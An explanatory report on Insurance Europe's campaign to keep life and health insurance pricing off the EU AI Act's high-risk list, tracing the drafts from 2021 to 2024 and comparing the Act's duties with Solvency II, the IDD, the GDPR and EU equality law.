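# Insurance Europe's campaign against high-risk classification of life and health insurance pricing in the EU AI Act

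## Insurance Europe and the AI Act's high-risk list

Insurance Europe, the federation of Europe's national insurance associations, has argued since 2021 that the EU should keep AI used in insurance off the AI Act's list of "high-risk" systems. The regulation, adopted in 2024, nevertheless lists AI used for risk assessment and pricing of individuals in life and health insurance, under point 5(c) of Annex III, which sets out high-risk uses by area. Motor, home and other insurance is not on the list.

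Insurance Europe still wanted insurance kept out of Annex III altogether when it published *Insurance industry shares position on EU’s Artificial Intelligence (AI) Act* (2023), while Parliament, Council and Commission were negotiating the final text. The argument has been about which uses of AI in insurance belong on the high-risk list, whether existing law already covers the risks, and whether statistical models that insurers have used for decades count as high-risk AI.

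### The federation

Insurance Europe is the Brussels-based federation of European insurers and reinsurers (companies that insure insurers). According to LobbyFacts' *Insurance Europe*, a data card drawn from the EU's public register of lobbyists, it had 37 member associations when the AI Act negotiations began, whose member companies accounted for around 95% of European premium income. European insurers paid out almost €1,100 billion a year in claims and directly employed more than 900,000 people. These are the federation's own figures. According to its *Transparency commitment*, Insurance Europe agrees its positions with the national associations.

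For 2020, the year before the Commission proposed the Act, Insurance Europe declared lobbying costs of between €6.5 million and €6.75 million and the equivalent of 35 full-time lobbyists. LobbyFacts warns that both numbers are extraordinarily high and that the federation may have over-declared them. In *The EU's lobby league table* (2025), the lobbying watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory examined 175 organisations in the register that each declared €1 million or more, and identified at least 12 whose figures seemed implausibly high.

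LobbyFacts also counts 55 meetings with the Commission, but does not show how many concerned the AI Act. Artificial intelligence is one of more than thirty subjects in the federation's entry, alongside pensions, motor insurance, taxation and nuclear liability. The figures therefore give an idea of the organisation's size, but not of what it spent on this law.

### How an insurer prices a life or health risk

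An insurer that receives an application for life or health cover must assess the risk and set a premium. Risk assessment, which insurers call underwriting, means judging how likely and how costly the applicant's claims are, and deciding whether and on what terms to insure.

An insurer bases a premium on the expected cost of claims, which is the probability of a claim multiplied by its average size. Suppose a one-year life policy pays €200,000 on death. If people with the applicant's characteristics die at a rate of one in a thousand per year, the expected claim is €200. The insurer then adds its expenses, the cost of the capital it must hold and a margin. If it puts the same applicant in a group with a death rate of three in a thousand, the expected claim rises to €600. Health insurance pricing follows the same principle but needs more estimates, because a person may claim many times and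 for very different amounts.

To choose the group, the insurer typically looks at age, smoking, medical history and occupation, and may ask for a doctor's report. It can then offer standard terms, charge more, exclude a condition, limit the cover or refuse the application.

This work doesn't require AI, but it all relies on data and models. The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), an EU supervisory body, wrote in *AI governance* (2022) that mathematical models are at the core of any insurer's business and that insurers use them for underwriting decisions, pricing, claims and fraud prevention. Insurers can use AI at each of these steps. A machine-learning model might estimate the probability of a claim from far more variables than an actuary would select by hand, or sort applications so that only some reach a human underwriter.

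*Artificial Intelligence Governance Principles* (2021), a report by an expert group that EIOPA convened, had already set out principles for insurers' use of AI. The group's views are not necessarily those of EIOPA. Insurance Europe quoted the report in its own paper in November 2021.

A mistake in this process, such as a record that wrongly shows a past illness, may lead the insurer to triple the premium or turn the applicant away. Bias is harder to spot, because an insurer is supposed to treat people differently according to risk. It can enter through proxies, which are neutral-looking factors that track a protected characteristic. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021), the study that accompanied its proposal for the Act, gives the example of postal codes, which can stand in for ethnic origin. A pricing model that relies on postal codes could therefore produce higher premiums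 for one ethnic group even if it contains no data on ethnicity.

Insurers also lack claims data on the people they refuse, so wrongful refusals do not show up in the data used to train their next model. Applicants are no better placed to find these errors. The Commission observed in the same study that people often do not know that an AI system played a part in a decision, and that this makes discrimination very difficult to prove.

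The consequences can go beyond the policy. A lender may require life cover before granting a mortgage, and a person without private health cover may have to pay for treatment that the public system does not provide. The legislators gave similar reasons for point 5(c) in the EU AI Act's *Recital 58*, an explanatory paragraph that precedes the articles. It refers to effects on people's livelihood and to "financial exclusion and discrimination".

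### What high-risk status requires

The Act sorts AI into four levels of risk, which the Commission describes on its overview page *AI Act*. The highest level covers nine prohibited practices, such as social scoring and harmful manipulation. High-risk systems come next, and the Act permits them only if the companies concerned meet legal duties. The third level covers systems with transparency duties, such as chatbots, whose users must be able to tell they are dealing with a machine. Most AI falls into the lowest level and carries few or no duties under the Act.

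A system can be high-risk either because it is part of a product that existing safety law regulates, such as a medical device or a lift, or because it serves a purpose named in Annex III. The annex covers eight areas, including biometrics, employment, migration and the courts. Point 5, on essential private and public services, covers life and health insurance, public benefits, credit scoring and emergency calls.

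Annex III classifies AI systems by their intended purpose, meaning the use for which the provider supplies them. The same mortality model could therefore be high-risk when an insurer uses it to price an individual's policy but outside the list when it serves another purpose. Under Recital 58, for example, AI systems provided for by Union law for calculating insurers' capital requirements should not count as high-risk.

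The Act exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that only perform a narrow procedural task. This exemption is unlikely to cover pricing because it excludes systems that profile individuals, and profiling includes the automated evaluation of a person's health or economic situation.

Most of the duties fall on the provider, which develops an AI system or has it developed and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, a scholarly introduction to the Act, places risk management and data governance among the requirements a provider must meet before the system reaches the market. In full, Articles 9 to 15 require the provider to:

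- identify and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life;
- use training and test data that are relevant and sufficiently representative, and examine them for bias;
- draw up technical documentation from which an authority can judge compliance;
- build in automatic logging of events, so that others can trace how the system operated;
- give deployers instructions that let them interpret and use the output properly;
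- design the system so that people can oversee it, override it and stop it; and
- achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

For an insurance system the provider checks its own compliance, without an outside certifier, and registers the system in an EU database.

The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must follow the instructions, assign oversight to competent people, monitor the system, keep the logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using high-risk AI in decisions about them. Deployers of point 5(c) systems must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use. The assessment must describe who the system will affect, how it could harm them and what the deployer will do if that harm occurs. An insurer that builds and uses its own pricing model has the duties of both provider and deployer.

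Under Article 99, the fine for breaching these duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (or whichever is lower, for small and medium-sized companies). An insurance group with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €300 million. The duties do not yet apply to point 5(c), because a 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them.

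### The Commission's proposal of April 2021

The European Commission's original proposal, published on 21 April 2021, did not include insurance on the high-risk list. Point 5 of Annex III named three uses: deciding who is eligible for public benefits, evaluating creditworthiness, and dispatching emergency services. BEUC, the federation of European consumer organisations, asked in *Regulating AI to protect the consumer* (2021) for the list to include AI that assesses insurance premiums.

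The impact assessment only partly explains why the European Commission classed credit scoring as high-risk but not insurance. The Commission started with 132 AI use cases compiled by standards bodies, added others from the public consultation and from Parliament, and screened them against ten criteria. These included how severe the harm could be, whether people can opt out, whether they are in a vulnerable position in relation to the system's user, whether the outcome is reversible, and how far existing EU law already prevents the risk. The Commission admitted that robust evidence of harm from AI was scarce.

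The Commission cited cases involving credit scoring but no comparable cases involving insurance. Researchers and civil society groups had found anomalies in the data of SCHUFA, Germany's leading credit-scoring company, and in 2018 a Finnish tribunal had prohibited a credit company from using certain statistical methods in its lending decisions.

In the Commission's account of how it drew up the high-risk list, insurance appears only in a proposal by the European Parliament to name whole sectors as risky, among them "finance, banking and insurance". The Commission rejected this method because a sector is too broad a category. A court's document management system, for example, is low-risk even though justice is a sensitive field. Parliament had also proposed a list of specific high-risk uses, which included granting loans but not pricing insurance. The Commission explained why it had left out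 some of Parliament's other candidates, such as algorithmic trading and taxation, but not why it had left out insurance pricing, since Parliament had not proposed it as a use.

This history later gave the federation one of its better arguments. When the Council adopted its negotiating position in December 2022 with insurance on the list, Insurance Europe objected in *Insurers criticise inclusion of sector in AI Act high-risk list* (2022) that nobody had carried out a proper impact assessment. Several of the Commission's ten criteria nonetheless fit life and health insurance rather well. An applicant with a chronic illness is in a weak position relative to the insurer and can hardly opt out of its pricing system. The criterion on existing law is the one that favours insurers.

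### Insurance Europe's first response

Insurance Europe set out its general view before the AI Act was proposed. In its *Response to EC White Paper on AI consultation* (2020), the federation wrote that the rules should cover only applications "with proven high risk" and significant effects on individuals' rights, and that new rules made sense only where current ones were insufficient. The questionnaire asked respondents to rate six concerns about AI, including discrimination and breaches of fundamental rights, from 1 to 5. Insurance Europe rated all six 3 and left blank a question about which use of AI worried it most. Among all respondents, 89% called discriminatory outcomes an important or very important concern.

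Insurance Europe rated the possible legal requirements much higher. It gave 5 to the quality of training data and to clear liability and safety rules, and 4 to record-keeping, information about the system, robustness and accuracy, and human oversight. These are close to the duties that the Act now imposes. At least at that stage, Insurance Europe was concerned about how many systems the duties would cover and had little objection to their content.

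The definition of an AI system was also the subject of Insurance Europe's response to the proposal itself, which it announced on 7 September 2021 in *Insurers call on EC to narrow its definition of AI*. It welcomed the aim of a proportionate, principles-based framework. The proposal's Annex III did not include insurance, so Insurance Europe had no entry to oppose.

The Commission started from the definition of AI by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which describes a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans define. The proposal changed "machine-based system" to software and added a list of techniques that would make software count as AI, including not only machine learning but also "statistical approaches". Insurance Europe objected that this wording would cover systems that nobody should regard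 as AI, and asked the Commission to return to the OECD text.

The federation's example was linear regression in the actuarial function, the unit of an insurer that coordinates the calculation of reserves and gives an opinion on underwriting policy. Actuaries relied on linear regression long before anyone proposed to regulate AI. It fits a weighted sum of factors, such as age and sum insured, to past results and uses the weights to predict new ones.

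Insurance Europe had a point about the proposal's wording, since linear regression is plainly a statistical approach. But the OECD definition, its proposed remedy, might also have covered linear regression, because a regression that runs on a computer and predicts claims is arguably a machine-based system that makes predictions for a human-defined objective. In a later submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, Insurance Europe again warned against definitions that capture linear regression.

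A broad definition of AI would have affected insurers relatively little as long as insurance stayed off Annex III, the high-risk list, because the Act imposes few duties on AI outside it. In November 2021 the Council of the EU (2021) circulated a draft that added AI systems for "insurance purposes" to point 5 of the annex.

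## How life and health insurance entered the list, 2021 to 2024

Slovenia was the first to put insurance on the high-risk list, in a compromise text it issued on 29 November 2021, after 18 governments had sent written comments on the Commission's proposal. Slovenia chaired the Council of the EU in the second half of 2021, and the chairing government, or Presidency, drafts such texts to bring the member states to a common position.

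The Council of the EU's Slovenian draft (2021) added a point 5(d) to Annex III, covering AI systems for "insurance premium setting, underwritings and claims assessments".

Slovenia's version of the entry was the broadest. It applied to every kind of insurance and did not mention natural persons (individuals, not companies), so it would have covered AI that prices a factory's fire policy. It gave small insurers no exemption, although the credit scoring entry exempted small-scale providers that built a system for their own use. It also included claims, which no later version did, so AI that decides whether a health insurer pays a hospital bill would have been high-risk.

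Slovenia's cover note mentions the addition without explanation, alongside two others: AI for digital infrastructure and AI for controlling emissions and pollution. The German insurers' association, GDV, welcomed a narrower definition of AI in its *Compromise proposal on the EU's legal framework for artificial intelligence*, but opposed classing the sector's diverse applications as high-risk "across the board".

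### The entry disappears in 2022

France took over the Presidency in January 2022 and issued a complete draft on 17 June. Czechia took over in July and presented a second draft on the 20th. The insurance entry had been removed by then, since two governments protested against its removal in their comments on the July text.

The Czech draft is more likely than the French one to have removed it. According to the Council of the EU's third Czech draft (2022), France had redrafted Articles 8 to 85 and Annexes IV to IX, which do not include the high-risk list. Czechia reopened discussion of how to classify high-risk systems with the other governments on 5 July and wrote the most widely supported option into its text. Italy also complained about an elimination in "the last text", which was then the Czech one. This evidence is not conclusive, because governments were commenting on the French changes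 at the same time.

The Presidency gave no reason for the removal when it later restored the entry. It may have wanted a shorter list. The Council also deleted three police and border uses from the annex: deepfake detection, crime analytics and travel document checks.

In its comments of 2 September, published as the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text for Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), Italy wrote that it "strongly opposes" the removal. It argued that leaving insurance out could harm consumers and would create different rules within one financial market, since AI for credit scoring stayed on the list. Italy proposed either restoring the Slovenian wording or listing the whole insurance sector and letting the Commission specify the high-risk uses with EIOPA. It cited EIOPA's *Letter to co-legislators on the AI Act* (2022) in support.

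Another delegation opposed the removal in comments released by the Council of the EU (2022). It argued that AI in insurance can affect a person's livelihood as much as AI that determines access to public benefits, which was still on the list. This is a good argument for life and health cover, but a weaker one for the rest of the Slovenian entry, because a wrongly priced travel policy, for example, rarely threatens anyone's livelihood.

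### The entry returns

Czechia put insurance back on the high-risk list on 19 October 2022. In its note accompanying the Council of the EU's fourth Czech draft (2022), it said a new point 5(e) would "reinsert some specific use cases" from insurance. The entry now covered "risk assessment and pricing" for "insurance products that include life and health insurance", but no longer included claims assessment.

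The October wording still left the entry's scope unclear. A travel policy with medical cover is arguably a product that includes health insurance, and the entry did not mention natural persons. Governments discussed the draft on 25 October and 8 November, and Czechia then tightened it. On 6 December, ministers adopted the tightened version as the general approach, the Council's negotiating position. It covers "risk assessment and pricing in relation to natural persons" and applies "in the case of life and health insurance".

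PYMNTS, a trade news site, described the choice of which insurance uses to list as "a heated topic" in the Council and reported that other insurance AI would remain subject to sectoral legislation. The member states' ambassadors nevertheless approved the text unanimously on 18 November.

The Council of the EU's general approach (2022) also kept an exemption that Czechia had introduced in October for micro and small enterprises. Under the EU's standard definition, these are firms with fewer than 50 employees and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million. The exemption applied only if the firm developed the system itself and used it to sell its own insurance products, so a small insurer that bought a pricing model from a software company did not qualify.

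The Council took this exemption from the entry on credit scoring, where it argued that such systems have a very limited impact and that customers can find alternatives on the market. For insurance, it cited only consistency within financial services. The credit scoring reasoning does not apply very well to insurance, because an applicant with a serious illness may have few alternatives.

By July 2022 the drafts had also narrowed the definition of AI. It covered only machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches, rather than all "statistical approaches". This seemed to answer the insurers' complaint about the Commission's definition. In September, however, Czechia added logistic regression to the recital as an example of a machine-learning technique. Logistic regression is a generalised linear model (GLM), a standard type of statistical model that actuaries use to combine weighted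 risk factors into an expected claim rate or cost. Insurers therefore could not assume that the narrower definition excluded their traditional models.

### Was insurance the only sector added?

Insurance Europe responded on the day the Council adopted its position. William Vidonja, its head of conduct of business, said that insurers were disappointed and that, apart from a restricted use case for digital infrastructure, insurance was "the only sector" the Council had added without proper analysis or an impact assessment. Insurance Europe said this went against the EU's own objectives for better regulation.

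Vidonja was right on a simple count. The Council's note to the general approach records exactly two additions to the Commission's list: critical digital infrastructure, and life and health insurance. The Slovenian addition on emissions and pollution had been dropped.

The Council's entry left out motor, home and commercial insurance, claims handling, fraud detection and marketing, so "sector" is too broad a word for what it had added. Insurance was the only new commercial field on the list, but the Council had also widened some of the Commission's existing entries. In education, for example, it added AI that evaluates learning outcomes in order to steer how people learn, and in policing it added systems that others use on behalf of the authorities.

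The complaint about the missing impact assessment is stronger. The Commission had assessed its own list but had not explained why it left out insurance pricing. The Council justified the addition in a single sentence of a recital, stating that insurers increasingly use such systems and that badly designed ones can have serious consequences for people's life and health. It gave no figures or cases.

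This did not make the decision unlawful, because Parliament and the Council committed in their 2016 agreement on better law-making to assess the impact of their substantial amendments only when they consider it "appropriate and necessary". Insurance Europe could still fairly accuse the Council of poor practice.

### Parliament's "eligibility" wording

In Parliament, the two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, presented a draft report in April 2022. The committees responsible planned to vote in early 2023 but did not do so until 11 May. The full Parliament adopted its position on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions.

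Parliament also put health and life insurance on the list, but it defined the use differently, as AI for "making decisions or materially influencing decisions on the eligibility of natural persons" for such insurance. It did not exempt small firms.

The difference matters most for people whom an insurer accepts on worse terms. Suppose an insurer's model puts an applicant in a group with three times the normal death rate. Refusing the application is a decision on eligibility, but if the insurer offers the policy at triple the premium, the applicant is eligible and pays more. One could argue that a prohibitive price amounts to a refusal, but Parliament's wording did not settle how high the price would have to be. The Council's wording avoided the problem by explicitly including pricing.

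### What Insurance Europe asked for in September 2023

By September 2023 both institutions wanted life and health insurance on the list, and they were negotiating the final text with the Commission in meetings known as trilogues. In the position paper it published that month, Insurance Europe made five requests:

- leave insurance out of Annex III altogether;
- failing that, use Parliament's wording on eligibility;
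- exempt insurance-based investment products (IBIPs), which combine an investment with insurance cover, such as a payment on death;
- give small firms no exemption; and
- let providers show that a listed system poses no significant risk.

The request for Parliament's wording mattered a good deal to insurers. Every insurer prices its policies, and under that wording a system that only sets premiums for people the insurer has already accepted could have stayed off the high-risk list.

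There is a reasonable case for exempting some IBIPs. If a savings policy pays out only slightly more than the value of the fund when the customer dies, the insurer bears little mortality risk and may not ask about health. But an exemption for the whole category would also have covered IBIPs with substantial life cover, for which an insurer may examine the applicant as it would for an ordinary life policy.

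The federation wanted fewer duties for insurers but opposed an exemption for small firms. The exemption would have spared some insurers costs that their larger competitors had to bear, and an applicant who is wrongly refused loses just as much whatever the insurer's size.

### The final wording

The negotiators reached a political agreement on 8 December 2023. The law firm Schoenherr's *AI-Act Draft Status 21 January 2024* (2024) reproduces the final draft. The entry, now point 5(c), still covers life and health insurance and uses the Council's wording, "risk assessment and pricing in relation to natural persons", but it no longer includes the small-firm exemption.

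Recital 58 keeps the Council's reasons and adds the effects on livelihoods and fundamental rights, which Parliament had also named in its own recital.

The table below compares how each version would have treated AI in five cases. It leaves aside the general exceptions for systems that pose little risk.

| Case | Slovenian text, November 2021 | Council, December 2022 | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
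|---|---|---|---|---|
| An insurer refuses a life applicant | High-risk | High-risk | High-risk | High-risk |
| An insurer accepts a life applicant but charges more | High-risk | High-risk | Probably not | High-risk |
| An insurer prices a motor policy | High-risk | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| A small insurer uses its own life or health model | High-risk | Exempt | High-risk if it affects eligibility | High-risk |
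| An insurer sells an IBIP to an individual | High-risk if AI underwrites or sets the premium | High-risk if AI assesses and prices the life cover | High-risk if AI affects eligibility for the life cover | High-risk if AI assesses and prices the life cover |

The IBIP row is the least certain because none of the four texts mentions IBIPs. The answer depends on whether a product counts as life insurance and on what the AI system does. The final Act leaves such questions to guidelines, which the Commission published in draft in 2026.

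A health insurer that uses AI to decide whether to accept a customer must comply with the high-risk duties, but because the Slovenian wording was dropped, point 5(c) does not cover AI that decides whether to pay that customer's claims. For someone who is already ill, the claims decision may well matter more.

### The exception for systems that pose no significant risk

Insurance Europe's last request concerned whether every system with a purpose listed in Annex III should be high-risk, even if it plays only a minor part in a decision. In its general approach, the Council exempted systems whose output is "purely accessory" to the decision.

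Estonia had criticised this filter in October 2022, in the Council of the EU's *Member State comments on first part of third compromise proposal on AIA*. It did not discuss insurance, but its objections fit underwriting well. Estonia pointed out that some of the most problematic systems only give a human decision-maker a score or suggestion. It also argued that a provider cannot know in advance how much its customers will rely on the output. A provider might escape its duties by stating in its contracts that customers may use the system only as an accessory, even though they use it differently.

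Parliament instead proposed that a listed system be high-risk only if it posed a significant risk of harm. A provider that believed its system posed no such risk would have to notify the national authority, which would have three months to object. In September 2023 the Presidency asked the member states for a revised mandate for the trilogue of 2 and 3 October. According to the Council of the EU (2023), the Presidency's proposal on classification combined elements of both institutions' approaches.

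The result is Article 6(3). A listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, including because it does not materially influence the decision. It must also meet at least one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- it detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper review; or
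- it performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

The provider makes this judgement itself. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the provider must document its reasons before the system reaches the market, register the system and show authorities the documentation on request. For insurance, the authority will normally be the national insurance supervisor, although EIOPA notes that member states may choose another.

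The exemption in Article 6(3) is largely unavailable to insurers, because a listed system is always high-risk if it profiles natural persons. The Act takes its definition of profiling from EU data protection law. A model that uses an applicant's age, smoking and medical history to estimate their probability of dying is profiling them, so the high-risk duties apply even if an underwriter makes the final decision.

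The exception can still cover a system that turns scanned medical reports into searchable text or finds duplicate applications, as long as the system does not evaluate the applicant. If it also sorts applications by expected risk, so that only the doubtful ones reach an underwriter, it is profiling people and the exception no longer applies.

Of the five requests from September 2023, the legislators met in full only the one that brought more insurers under the Act:

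| Request | Outcome | What the Act provides |
|---|---|---|
| Leave insurance out of Annex III | Refused | Point 5(c) lists life and health insurance |
| Use Parliament's eligibility wording as a fallback | Refused | The entry names risk assessment and pricing |
| Exempt IBIPs | Refused | The text contains no exemption |
| Give small firms no exemption | Met | Point 5(c) applies to insurers of any size |
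| Let providers show that a system poses no significant risk | Partly met | Article 6(3) allows it, but not for systems that profile people |

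## Whether existing insurance and equality law already covers the risk

Insurance Europe's main argument against the high-risk classification was that existing law deals with the risks of AI in insurance. Insurers need a licence and work under permanent supervision, and the rules on governance, sales and personal data apply whether or not AI sets the premium. On this view, a second set of duties would add costs and might lead to conflicting instructions from two authorities. When Insurance Europe criticised the Council in December 2022, it said that duplicate rules would hinder innovation "without bringing any benefits to consumers".

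The federation also argues that critics confuse discrimination with ordinary pricing. Insurance Europe's *Views of the EU insurance industry on artificial intelligence*, published in June 2020, defines differentiation as treating different situations differently, and discrimination as treating comparable situations differently. In a paper on a planned consumer law, Insurance Europe (2025) added that low-risk customers may not want to pay more than their own risk justifies. If enough of them leave, the average claim among those who stay rises, and so does the premium. Requiring insurers to ignore real differences in risk could therefore make cover more expensive for the people who need it most.

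This is a serious argument, but it depends on existing law either preventing discriminatory prices or making insurers look for them.

### Solvency II, the IDD and the GDPR

Solvency II, the directive on insurers' capital, governance and risk management, mainly protects policyholders against an insurer that cannot pay. In its October 2025 messages to the Commission, Insurance Europe relied on Articles 41, 44 and 46, which require effective governance, risk management and internal control. It also cited detailed rules on data quality, and Articles 38 and 49, under which an insurer remains responsible for work it outsources, for example to a data vendor.

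An insurer that let an untested model set its life premiums would probably breach Solvency II, but the directive's rules address the risk of loss to the insurer. The data quality rules that Insurance Europe cites chiefly concern technical provisions, the reserves an insurer holds for future claims. Article 209 requires life premiums to be high enough to meet the insurer's commitments, but no equivalent article stops insurers from charging one group too much. Nothing in Solvency II requires an insurer to test a pricing model for discrimination, and a model that overcharges some customers may even improve the insurer's finances.

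The Insurance Distribution Directive (IDD) protects customers more directly. Article 17 requires distributors to act honestly, fairly and professionally in customers' best interests, and Article 20 requires any product they propose to match the customer's demands and needs. Under Article 25, insurers must define a target market for each product, assess the risks to that market and test the product before selling it.

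That test is about whether the product suits its intended buyers, and a policy can suit everyone who buys it while its price keeps other people from buying it. Article 17 is more useful here, since EIOPA has treated some pricing practices as breaches of the duty of fairness, such as repeatedly raising renewal premiums for customers who are unlikely to switch. But the article does not mention discrimination or require a test for it.

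The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires insurers to tell applicants what they do with their data and, if a decision is fully automated, to give them meaningful information about the logic behind it. Article 22 prohibits fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human review.

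In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a SCHUFA credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The same reasoning could apply to a risk score that an underwriter routinely follows. Under a GDPR recital, companies should prevent discriminatory effects when they profile people, but a recital does not create a duty by itself. The GDPR also restricts the use of data on ethnicity, which an insurer would need in order to check its prices for ethnic bias.

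Insurance Europe cites the GDPR as a safeguard but wants authorities to apply parts of it less strictly. Insurance Europe (2024) complained that the exceptions in Article 22 are too narrow in practice, because authorities rarely accept that full automation is "necessary" for an insurance contract. In its *Digital Omnibus* paper of March 2026, it welcomed a Commission proposal to clarify the point. The federation may be right about the interpretation, but adopting it would give applicants less protection under the GDPR against automated pricing than they have now.

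### Equality law

Equality law deals with discriminatory pricing most directly, but Insurance Europe seldom mentions it. In its December 2022 statement, it referred only to "fundamental rights and data protection". In its October 2025 messages, it discussed Solvency II and the IDD article by article but did not name an equality directive.

The clearest exception is a late-2025 leaflet on consumer data, in which Insurance Europe cites the Gender Directive and the Racial Equality Directive. In the same leaflet, it describes the AI Act's high-risk duties as "an additional layer of protection to consumers". That is hard to reconcile with the December 2022 claim that consumers would gain nothing.

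The Gender Directive of 2004 let member states permit different premiums for men and women if accurate actuarial data supported them. Test-Achats, a Belgian consumer organisation, challenged this exception, and the Court of Justice struck it down in March 2011, with effect from 21 December 2012. Under new contracts, insurers may no longer charge men and women different premiums because of their sex, however good their data. On this point equality law is stricter than the AI Act, and it covers motor insurance as well as life and health.

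Factors that correlate with sex are harder to judge. Under the Commission's guidelines on the judgment, insurers may use them only if a legitimate aim objectively justifies doing so and their use is appropriate and necessary. EIOPA's *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025) repeats the Commission's examples from motor insurance, where insurers may price by engine size even if men drive more powerful cars, but not by the driver's height or weight.

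The Racial Equality Directive of 2000 prohibits direct and indirect discrimination in services offered to the public, including insurance. An insurer that charges higher premiums in certain postal codes would therefore need an objective justification if those premiums mainly affected one ethnic group.

EU law has no equivalent ban on discrimination by age, disability, religion or sexual orientation outside employment. The Commission proposed one in 2008, but the Council must adopt it unanimously and has not done so. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it planned to withdraw the proposal, but it later kept it. National laws fill part of the gap. Germany, for instance, lets insurers differentiate by age or disability only on recognised actuarial principles. The UN disability convention, which the EU has joined, requires its parties to prohibit discrimination in health and life insurance,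 but it binds governments, not insurers.

Age and disability matter far more in life and health insurance than in most other services, so the gap is widest in the field that point 5(c) covers.

Even where equality law applies, it mostly takes effect after discrimination has occurred. A claimant must present facts that suggest discrimination before the insurer has to prove that there was none. An applicant knows their own premium but not what the insurer charges everyone else. Neither directive explicitly requires an insurer to test a model before using it.

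### EIOPA's letter of July 2022

EIOPA supported much of Insurance Europe's argument while the Council was still negotiating. In *EIOPA letter to co-legislators on the Artificial Intelligence Act*, EIOPA's chair, Hielkema (2022), told the Commission, Parliament's two lead negotiators and the Czech finance minister that insurance uses should not join the high-risk list "at this stage". She argued that the Act should recognise the relevance of AI in insurance but leave the details to insurance legislation, and that a comprehensive impact assessment could later establish whether any use belonged on the list.

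The letter argued that insurers and supervisors had dealt with the risks of mathematical models for decades, and that actuaries already provided human oversight of pricing that other sectors lacked. It also said that insurers are allowed to use data in pricing, such as age and disability, that some other industries are not, and that some of the Act's duties, such as having a quality management system, would overlap with Solvency II.

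Hielkema acknowledged in the letter that AI was not widely used when the EU adopted Solvency II and the IDD, and that the technology's specific features "were not taken into account". In EIOPA's 2019 review of motor and health insurance, 31% of participating companies already used AI. EIOPA's response at the time was the non-binding report by its expert group. EIOPA proposed to add its own guidelines, which insurers could build into their existing procedures.

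The letter also recommended that, if legislators did list insurance, they focus on lines of business that matter for fundamental rights and on systems that affect many individuals, and define claims management narrowly. The final entry is limited to life and health cover for individuals, which largely follows this advice. Italy cited the letter in support of listing insurance, although the letter opposed a listing at that time.

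In *Acting on AI*, published in Insurance Europe's annual report, Hielkema wrote that the implementing rules of Solvency II already contained detailed provisions on data quality, model validation, calibration and record-keeping, which "clearly overlap" with the high-risk duties. But many of these provisions concern the models that insurers use to calculate capital requirements, which Recital 58 keeps off the high-risk list, so the overlap is considerably smaller for pricing models.

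### What the Act accepts from existing law and what it adds

The legislators did act on EIOPA's request to give insurers the same cross-references to financial law as banks. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 17* requires every provider of a high-risk system to run a quality management system, but a financial institution meets most of this duty by complying with the governance rules of financial services law. *Recital 158* confirms that this applies to insurers and insurance intermediaries, and provides for similar relief from the deployer's duty to monitor a system.

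This relief does not cover three parts of the quality management duty: risk management, post-market monitoring, and reporting of serious incidents. An insurer can build them into its existing procedures, but complying with Solvency II does not satisfy them. Excluding them from the relief seems sensible, because these are the parts that deal with harm to people outside the company.

The Act's most important addition for pricing is the duty in Article 10 to examine data for bias, including bias that could lead to discrimination prohibited under Union law. Providers must also take measures against such bias. Van Bekkum (2024) describes this as a new obligation, and EIOPA's *Regulatory framework applicable to AI systems in the insurance sector* (2024) also lists it among the features that the Act introduces for the sector.

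Article 10, as adopted in 2024, also allowed providers to use sensitive data such as ethnicity where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. This eased the problem the GDPR creates for testing. But the article regulates a model's input data more closely than the resulting premiums, and it sets no limit on how far premiums may differ between groups.

The deployer must carry out the fundamental rights impact assessment. According to AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27*, an insurer must describe the process in which it will use the system, how long and how often it will use it, the likely harms and its planned response to them, how people will oversee the system, and how it will handle complaints.

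The insurer must keep the assessment up to date and notify the supervisory authority of the results. It may rely on an earlier assessment in similar cases. Article 27 does not require the insurer to publish the assessment or run a statistical test, and does not expressly forbid it from using the system if it finds a serious risk.

Insurance Europe wants the EU to drop this assessment or merge it with the data protection impact assessment that the GDPR requires for risky data processing. But it concedes that the new assessment goes beyond personal data and "covers broader fundamental rights considerations". Its complaint about unequal treatment is fair, because banks and insurers must assess fundamental rights for credit scoring and for life and health pricing, while a private employer that uses high-risk AI to select staff generally need not.

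Article 27 already limits duplication, because an insurer can use its data protection assessment for any element that it covers and add only the rest. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) reports on a note that the legal scholar Alessandro Mantelero prepared for the Commission's research directorate. The note found that data protection assessments in practice pay only limited attention to other rights, which suggests that insurers may have a substantial amount to add. It is advice for researchers, not official guidance on the Act.

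### Insurance Europe's map of overlapping articles

In March 2026 Insurance Europe gave its most specific account of the overlap. It paired two articles of the AI Act with articles of existing laws, including the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which governs financial companies' IT security. The table compares the content of each pair.

| AI Act | Existing law | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
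| Article 9, risk management | Solvency II, Articles 41 and 44 | Partial. Both require a continuous process, but Article 9 concerns risks to people's health, safety and rights, and Solvency II mainly risks to the insurer |
| Article 9, risk management | DORA, Articles 5 to 15 | Partial. DORA covers IT failures and attacks, which is closer to the AI Act's Article 15 on robustness and cybersecurity |
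| Article 9, risk management | IDD, Article 25 | Partial, but closer. Insurers must assess risks to customers, though only to the product's target market |
| Article 13, information for deployers | IDD, Article 18 | Very little. Article 18 tells customers who the seller is and how to complain |
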